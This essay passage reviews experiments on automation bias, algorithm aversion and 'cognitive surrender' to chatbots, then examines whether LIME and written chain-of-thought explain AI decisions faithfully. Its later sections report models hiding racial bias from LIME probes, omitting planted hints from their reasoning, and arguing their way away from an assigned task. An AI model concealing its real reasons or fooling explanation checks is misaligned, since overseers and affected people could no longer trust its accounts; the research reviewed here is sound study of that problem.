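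The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86. That article is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on developers, but it protects people only against systems that count as high-risk, so a rejected borrower may be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

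Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias. A bank can meet part of this requirement with a training course, but a loan officer who understands automation bias may still accept whatever the system recommends.

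## Whether people defer without question, and whether it resembles religious belief

Psychologists have been studying people in that loan officer's position since the early 1990s. They give someone an automated adviser, arrange for it to be wrong some of the time, and count how often the person follows the wrong advice. If people usually do, O'Gieblyn is right that they accept answers too readily, but this doesn't establish blind faith, because they may not know the advice is bad. Someone with blind faith would keep following the system after learning that it makes mistakes, so the most informative experiments are those in which people see it fail.

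### Pilots and a failing engine

In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani had airline crews deal with engine trouble in a NASA flight simulator. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that read the aircraft's state for them. The electronic checklist called for shutting down one engine, although the instruments showed that this engine was recovering and the other was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with paper. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cites the same percentages, as does Bridle in *New Dark Age*. Figures this round could come from as few as four crews in each group, so the exact size of the difference doesn't mean much. Mosier and colleagues concluded that checklists of this kind discourage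 crews from gathering information.

Aviation Today also reports that nearly all the pilots who saw a false fire warning on their screens shut down an engine in response. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. Despite these answers, they trusted the warning by Nguyen's test, because they didn't question it when it appeared.

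In a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a similar experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated plane while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They also missed an average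 of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

The students didn't think highly of the aid, even though their behavior looks like blind obedience. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. With the aid, they responded correctly to 89 events, compared with 84 for the students who had no aid. However, someone who only did what the aid said would have scored 88, so the students' own attention to the instruments added almost nothing. They were probably just busy with the joystick and glad not to have to watch the gauges.

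### A mood meter that moved at random

A system that claims to read your feelings is harder to check than an ordinary gauge. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about events that had affected them. The researchers said an intelligent algorithm controlled an on-screen gauge, the E-meter, which appeared to show how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge actually moved at random as people typed, with a slight drift in one direction. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

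Several people tested the meter and came away convinced that it worked. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and decided that it was recognising pleasant words. Others made excuses for it. When the meter didn't match one writer's mood, the writer took the blame, explaining, "I did not give it enough to work with", much as Job's friends blamed Job for his suffering.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that twelve participants are too few to estimate how common this is. They were also still adjusting the system between the first four participants. A bigger problem is that no participants saw the same meter described differently. People readily find truth in vague horoscopes, so a random meter might have impressed the participants without any mention of an algorithm.

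### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported almost the opposite behaviour in 2015. Participants in their five experiments could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do on their course. They had to bet on either a simple statistical model or a person, often themselves. The model was more accurate. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of the people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Even people who had watched it beat the human tended to abandon it. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*, and argued that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

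In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described *algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

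weight given to advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was then advised 170 would typically move to 159 if the advice came from an algorithm and 156 if it came from other people. People relied more on the algorithm than on other people, but still gave more weight to their own guesses.

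These results are compatible because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants also favoured the model until they had watched it perform. Logg and her colleagues also found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment instead of a stranger's.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts, so a radiologist may be less inclined to defer than a patient. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that it was also stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). Their finding is somewhat reassuring for O'Gieblyn, who worries most about people handing over questions of justice and meaning.

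In 2025 Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to people. They found that people preferred AI when they both thought it was more capable than a human and didn't think the task called for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred the human. Someone might therefore welcome AI for detecting fraud but want a person to conduct her job interview.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone is harder to reconcile with blind faith. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was better than the person, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. If people had always followed the AI, they would have matched its results, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. But most of the experiments predate current chatbots,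 which explain themselves fluently and answer questions on almost anything.

### Surrendering to ChatGPT

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people with the chatbot GPT-4o. They call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for the arithmetic while still working out which sum to do.

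The experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory each attempted seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

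People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people's readiness to surrender was "pretty shocking".

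The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answers by themselves. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents would count as following the chatbot when she merely agreed with it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice reduced correct answers from 46% to 31.5%, so people missed nearly a third of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved. That is still a large loss, especially since the figures include puzzles on which they never consulted the chatbot.

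It is also hard to call these people unreasonable. ChatGPT usually solves well-known puzzles like the bat and ball correctly, so anyone who had used it before had some evidence for trusting it, but Shaw and Nave had secretly made it less accurate. They accept that surrender isn't always irrational, since following a better system may be the best choice. Some participants may also have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, which would be a mistake in reasoning but not a failure to scrutinise.

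In the second experiment, which tested the effect of a time limit, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without it. Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to be misled, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to be.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies Shaw and Nave's distinction to students who used generative AI for maths problems and retained less. It argues that calculators didn't have this effect because they left the reasoning to the student. That may be right, but students who spend less time on problems also get less practice, so low retention doesn't show that they had stopped questioning the answers.

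### Rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people attempted the puzzles online. Roughly half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This gave them a reason to be careful and a chance to notice that the chatbot made mistakes.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
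| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Wrong answers followed after consulting it | 80% | 58% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it. People followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, so they hadn't simply come to distrust it, and their behavior was much closer to calibrated trust than to blind faith.

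But people given rewards and feedback may have rejected more wrong answers because they were trying harder at the puzzles, not because they had learned to doubt the chatbot. They also did much better than the other group without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 64% to 46% and the other group's from 42% to 31%, so each group lost a little more than a quarter of the answers it would otherwise have got right. This suggests that wrong advice was about as damaging with rewards and feedback as without them, though the comparison is rough because each participant attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot. Since the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show the effect of feedback alone.

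### People who stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to decline to answer when they have no good evidence. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to appear in a chatbot's training text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

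In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, the researchers also asked participants how confident they were. Those with access to AI answered 10% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

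These people had little reason to admit ignorance, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. So in three of the experiments, the researchers gave some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. When reminded of this before every question, people with access to AI asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI, with the same money at stake, declined 41%. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above many search results.

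With those payments, it makes sense to answer whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had money at stake and access to AI reported an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense by their own estimate. Their mistake was being so confident, but that confidence may have come from experience. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A person who has found chatbots good at film trivia has some grounds for believing the next answer, but probably not enough to be 74% sure of a detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

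The participants also didn't learn during the task that the advice was usually wrong. The experiments show that people will accept an answer on thin evidence, but not that they would keep accepting answers after seeing evidence against them.

### How much trust falls

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool turn written instructions into diagrams. The researchers controlled whether each person saw one, three or five errors in ten attempts. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

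If the tool works 90% of the time, the chance to use it is worth 45 cents. The table compares that figure with what people offered.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average offer | Value at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors offered less, which we would not expect if their faith were blind. But they seem to have adjusted too little, since their offers fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and doubts about their ability to do so may explain why even the first group offered so little. If those doubts reduced the value by two-fifths in every case, the first group's offer would be exactly right, but the third group should still have offered 15 cents instead of 21.

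Anthis and colleagues also expected people to react more strongly if the tool failed on simple diagrams, because that would make it seem less predictable, but they found no significant difference. Current AI systems often fail at things people find easy, and users may not become as cautious as they should after such mistakes.

Dietvorst's participants reacted much more sharply. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the choice people faced. Dietvorst's participants could bet on a human forecast instead, whereas those in the diagram experiment only decided whether to pay for the tool. People may be quicker to abandon a machine when they have an alternative.

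### Programmers

Surveys don't support O'Gieblyn's charge that programmers who use AI to write code have blind faith in it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. More of them distrusted the accuracy of the output (46%) than trusted it (33%), and only 3% trusted it highly. Trust had fallen since the previous year, although use had grown. The most common complaint was about answers that were almost right. These developers were finding mistakes and trusting the tools less, which people with blind faith wouldn't do.

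However, a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026 suggests that their behaviour doesn't always match what they say. Of more than 1,100 developers, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in these figures. Still, they are consistent with what He and colleagues found at the company they studied, where people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes. Like the pilots who said they wouldn't act on a warning alone, some developers seem to trust the output in practice while saying they don't.

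In a trial METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of the tasks. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they were not deferring without question. But they overestimated how much the tool helped, believing it had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones.

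Beginners may be more dependent on AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports how software engineering students relied on AI for their projects, by their own accounts. When two of them got stuck, they turned to AI even more instead of changing how they used it or trying to repair their own understanding. A third said that in unfamiliar parts of a project, the AI changed so many things at once that it was hard to tell whether it was on the right track.

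In these cases failure didn't reduce reliance, so they come closer to blind faith than anything in the surveys. But the students don't sound like believers. One felt ashamed of relying on AI "rather than my own knowledge", and another called it a gaslighter. They seem to have kept using it because they could no longer finish the work without it. A driver who has followed a bad satellite navigation system into an unfamiliar town may keep following it for the same reason, without any confidence in it. Interviews with a few students can't show how common this is, though many people who have let a chatbot write code they didn't understand will recognize the experience.

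### Thinking about God

None of these experiments compared reliance on AI with religious belief, but Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright studied a connection between the two in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In eight experiments with 2,462 participants, they prompted some people to think about God, then measured how willing all participants were to consider recommendations from AI or from a person on subjects such as food, investment funds and dental treatment. People who had been thinking about God were more open to AI recommendations. The researchers also found a matching pattern in data from 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers.

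Karataş and Cutright's explanation for this differs from O'Gieblyn's view, which the result seems at first to support. They found that thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that human beings are fallible, so people relied less on human advice. They also tested whether people accepted AI because it seemed mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for that explanation. If they are right, religion makes AI more attractive by lowering people's opinion of one another.

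In 2024 Don Moore and colleagues published a letter in the same journal that questioned whether thinking about God increases acceptance of AI. Researchers have also had trouble reproducing other experiments that use brief reminders of religion to change behaviour, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one. Even if the effect is real, being willing to consider advice is much weaker than deferring to it without question.

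Evidence from religious settings points the other way. In 2023 Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported that worshippers found robot preachers less credible than human ones. In one experiment, visitors to a Taoist temple were randomly assigned to hear a sermon from a robot or a human, and those who heard the robot showed less religious commitment afterwards than those who heard the human. The researchers suggested that people expect a preacher to have a mind and to believe the sermon. If so, religious people don't give a machine spiritual authority just because it preaches.

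Some people take spiritual questions to chatbots. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in which people described using chatbots for comfort and to think about faith, morality and the meaning of life. They warn that AI might replace existing spiritual authorities for some users. However, people who post on Reddit about such conversations aren't typical, and asking a chatbot about God is different from treating the chatbot as a god. Huang and colleagues also note that research on AI and religion remains largely conceptual, so there is little evidence to test their warning.

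### Astrology

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, looked for a link between belief in AI and belief in astrology. In the experiment, 238 people answered questions about astrology and personality and played an investment game. They then received fictitious predictions about their future investments, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. People who found the AI prediction convincing also tended to find the other two convincing. Those with paranormal beliefs were more likely to believe the predictions, but a more reflective style of thinking made no significant difference. Lee borrows the term "rational superstition" from earlier work to describe this pattern.

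The link with personality psychology makes the result less damning than that phrase suggests. Psychologists measure personality with standard questionnaires and can predict some behaviour with modest success, so believing one of their predictions isn't superstitious. A simpler explanation is that some people rate any prediction highly. The content of the predictions may have added to this effect, because half of the participants got good news from all three sources (the computer, astrology and personality psychology) and the other half got bad news. Lee found that people rated good news as more valid and reliable, so participants who liked hearing that they would make money had the same reason to believe all three.

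Lee's experiment shows that people will believe an AI prediction that has no basis, as Springer's participants believed the mood meter. But Lee's participants didn't find out whether the predictions came true, so the experiment can't show whether their belief would have lasted.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

In 2020 the anthropologist Beth Singler published a study of tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". People used it when a platform showed them something they liked, when their posts became popular, or when an app sent them well-paid work. One passenger used it after finding an empty row on a long flight. Singler sees the phrase as part of a wider habit of speaking about AI as if it were a god. She argues that such language counts against the idea that technological progress simply drives out religion.

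The tweets are good evidence that people readily use religious language when an unseen system affects their lives, but much weaker evidence of belief. Many people say "thank God" without believing in God, and some of the tweets were surely jokes. People who say that an algorithm has blessed them do not necessarily submit to it either. A video maker may use the phrase and then test different titles to see which attract more viewers. To find out whether such people defer more than others, a researcher would have to observe what they do when the algorithm stops working in their favour.

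### Faith after failure

Religious belief doesn't always survive failure either. The best-known evidence that it can comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by Leon Festinger and two colleagues of a small group in the Chicago area. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954. According to the book, when the flood didn't come, members who had been waiting together became more eager to win converts. In 2025 Thomas Kelly disputed this, using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the group had already been seeking converts and that its members soon gave up their beliefs.

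If Kelly is right, even a famous example of blind faith was less blind than psychologists thought. A person who stops trusting a chatbot after it makes mistakes may therefore resemble many believers whose prophecies fail.

The experiments also cover very short periods. Shaw and Nave's participants attempted seven puzzles, and the people in the diagram study watched ten attempts. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year may see it fail hundreds of times and still find it too convenient to give up. Shaw and Nave suggest studying people for longer to see whether their trust grows or fades and whether they get better at spotting mistakes. With users' consent, researchers could plant errors in the users' work and compare how many the users catch in the first month and the twelfth.

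## Whether explanations make trust better founded

Shaw and Nave's chatbot added a short explanation to every answer, including the wrong ones, and people still followed most of its wrong answers. This is a problem for critics who think explanations would prevent blind faith. An explanation may be false, if the system reached its answer in a different way. Even a true explanation may not help people tell a right answer from a wrong one.

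### How a post hoc method explains one decision

Many post hoc explanations come from a second program that never looks inside the first. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. To explain why the bank's network put the bakery owner's risk of default at 8%, LIME would work roughly like this:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of her application, with a lower rent in one, an extra late payment in another, and several changes in most.
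2. It runs every copy through the network and records the estimated risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her real application.
4. It looks for a short formula that comes as close as possible to the network's estimates, counting the heavily weighted copies most.
5. It reports the largest terms in that formula as the reasons.

If *f*(*z*) is the network's estimate for a copy *z*, *g*(*z*) the formula's estimate and *π*(*z*) the copy's weight, LIME chooses *g* to minimise the sum, over all the copies, of

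*π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

with a penalty for formulas that use too many facts. The result might be

estimated risk = 8% + 1.5 points for each extra $500 of monthly rent + 0.5 points for each extra late payment.

The bank could then tell her that rent was the main reason. For a photograph or a piece of writing, the copies have patches or words missing, and the explanation appears as highlights on the parts that made the most difference.

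### Where the imitation goes wrong

The formula imitates the network's answers to applications like hers. It doesn't describe the network's calculation, and the bank still uses the network to make the decision, as Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) points out. If LIME spreads its copies more widely, the main reason may change from rent to late payments, much as the slope of a straight line changes when it is fitted to a longer stretch of a curve. Many of the copies also describe businesses that couldn't exist, such as a bakery with large sales and no costs, and nobody knows whether the network's estimates for those are sensible.

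In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit LIME's use of unnatural copies to hide a model's bias. They built a model that judged real defendants entirely by race but detected the copies and judged those by a harmless factor. LIME then reported the harmless factor as the reason for the model's decisions. Volkswagen had cheated emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected when a car was being tested.

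Boris Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2021 that post hoc explanations of medical AI are fool's gold. A doctor who reads one may think she understands the system when she understands only a simpler model that resembles it. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note as evidence for this view that explanation methods have produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

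They defend the methods anyway, because scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are strictly false, and a rough account of a network may still help a doctor predict how its output would change if the patient's details were different. They also cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted suspicious areas than with the black box alone. The highlights made the radiologists more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

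A false reason can mislead people even when it is sensible. In one of their examples, a manager rejects a proposal and says there is no money for it, but he is really worried about his own job. Lack of money would be a good reason, but a colleague who finds the money will discover that the manager still rejects the proposal.

### What a chatbot writes before it answers

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer. A language model produces text in small pieces and calculates each one from everything written so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer, whereas LIME's formula has no effect on the network it describes. But the language model also performs billions of calculations for each piece of text, and the written reasoning may leave out whatever mattered most in them.

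Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) suggests that the reasoning steps a model writes out are more dependable on hard problems, which it can't solve without them, than on easy ones, where it may write them routinely without needing them. That is plausible, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers after steps that needn't mean anything to a reader. It adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the original reasoning.

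### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so they test whether its written reasoning is accurate by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

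Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation.

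These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. Young found 74.8%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. His average for all 12 models rises to 82.6% if a different automated judge decides what counts as acknowledging a hint. He also asked each question only once without a hint, so a few answers may have changed by chance, leaving the model no hint to acknowledge.

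By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are the text users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, mentions appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint, but mentions of it appeared less than 2% of the time.

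Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say that one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the question is reversed. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were supposed to stay true to a source text. When Claude was inclined to dispute the text, 65.1% of its reasoning argued that the text was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who read that reasoning without seeing the original instruction would probably think it responsible, and wouldn't notice that Claude had replaced the task.

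### Looking inside the network

Some researchers try to follow the calculation itself. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of units produced an estimate of about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which isn't what the network had done.

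Explanations of this kind are far better than LIME's, because researchers can alter the units they identified and see whether the answer changes as predicted. But they are slow to produce and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and many of those prompts were only a sentence long.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested quicker tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of the function's output as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The misleading names had evidently caused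 most of the errors.

The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Sometimes the model could also use one of three tools that translate the numbers passing through a network into words or recognisable features. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. Their output usually referred to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

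Similar tools had done well in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and then tried to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those quirks were easier to spot because they showed up as ideas unrelated to the conversation. Their result doesn't rule out methods like Lindsey's, because they tested only tools that read a network's activity without changing it. But companies also use such tools to check whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and nobody can verify that answer by renaming a variable.

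### Nylon stockings

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

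Another of their experiments closely resembled the planted-hint test. People who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

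Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained one model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using the same information. The second model predicted just as well, so they found no sign that the first was using information about itself that the second lacked.

This partly supports the complaint that people hold machines to a double standard. But a loan officer who tells the bakery owner that her rent was too high has committed herself to that reason. The owner can come back with a lower rent, or point to a café with the same rent that got a loan, and the officer will have to lend to her or find a better reason. It matters less whether rent was the officer's original reason. A program that explains the network's decision afterwards commits nobody to the reason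 it gives, and the network will judge the owner's next application as it would have without the explanation.

### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Even a false explanation might be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. In most of the early studies that seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even a nonsensical explanation.

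Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either highlights from LIME or phrases a person had chosen. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument a person had written.

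On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, though, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and may have learned to be wary of the AI.

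Experts also have trouble using explanations to spot a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of clinicians who used AI to help interpret chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased, such as one that treated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. In the published results, biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When they could also see which parts of the image had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points. A radiologist can check whether a highlighted spot is really a lesion, but highlighting over the lungs doesn't show that the model was responding to the patient's age.

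### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation may persuade people even if it has no content. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60% of people let her in if she gave no reason, and 93% did if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing. Giving a real reason, that she was in a rush, did no better. But when she had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

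Malin Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea in 2019 with a program that recommended food. People who received explanations with no information, which the researchers called "placebic", reported about as much trust in the program as people who received real explanations. The study had only 30 participants and measured what they said rather than what they did. Langer's result also suggests that people would examine an empty explanation more closely if the decision mattered more than what to eat.

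### Newer tests with language models

Language models write explanations that are much more convincing than highlighted words. Palod and colleagues gave people eight difficult science and maths problems, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and paid them for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

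| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so chance could easily produce differences of six or seven points in the last column.

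Participants also rated how well the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards and it had played no part in the AI's reasoning.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result for explanations. People answering LSAT questions got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's prediction and 72.5% right when they also saw a language model's explanation. With explanations, they followed more of the AI's correct predictions (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and more often answered correctly when it was wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%). These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw only its predictions would have scored higher by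 following it blindly, and people who also saw explanations outperformed it.

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. The physics problems in Palod's study required knowledge that most participants lacked. This difference can't fully account for the results, because Bansal's participants also benefited little from explanations on LSAT questions. But those explanations were at most two sentences long, so there was less to check.

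### When an explanation makes checking cheap

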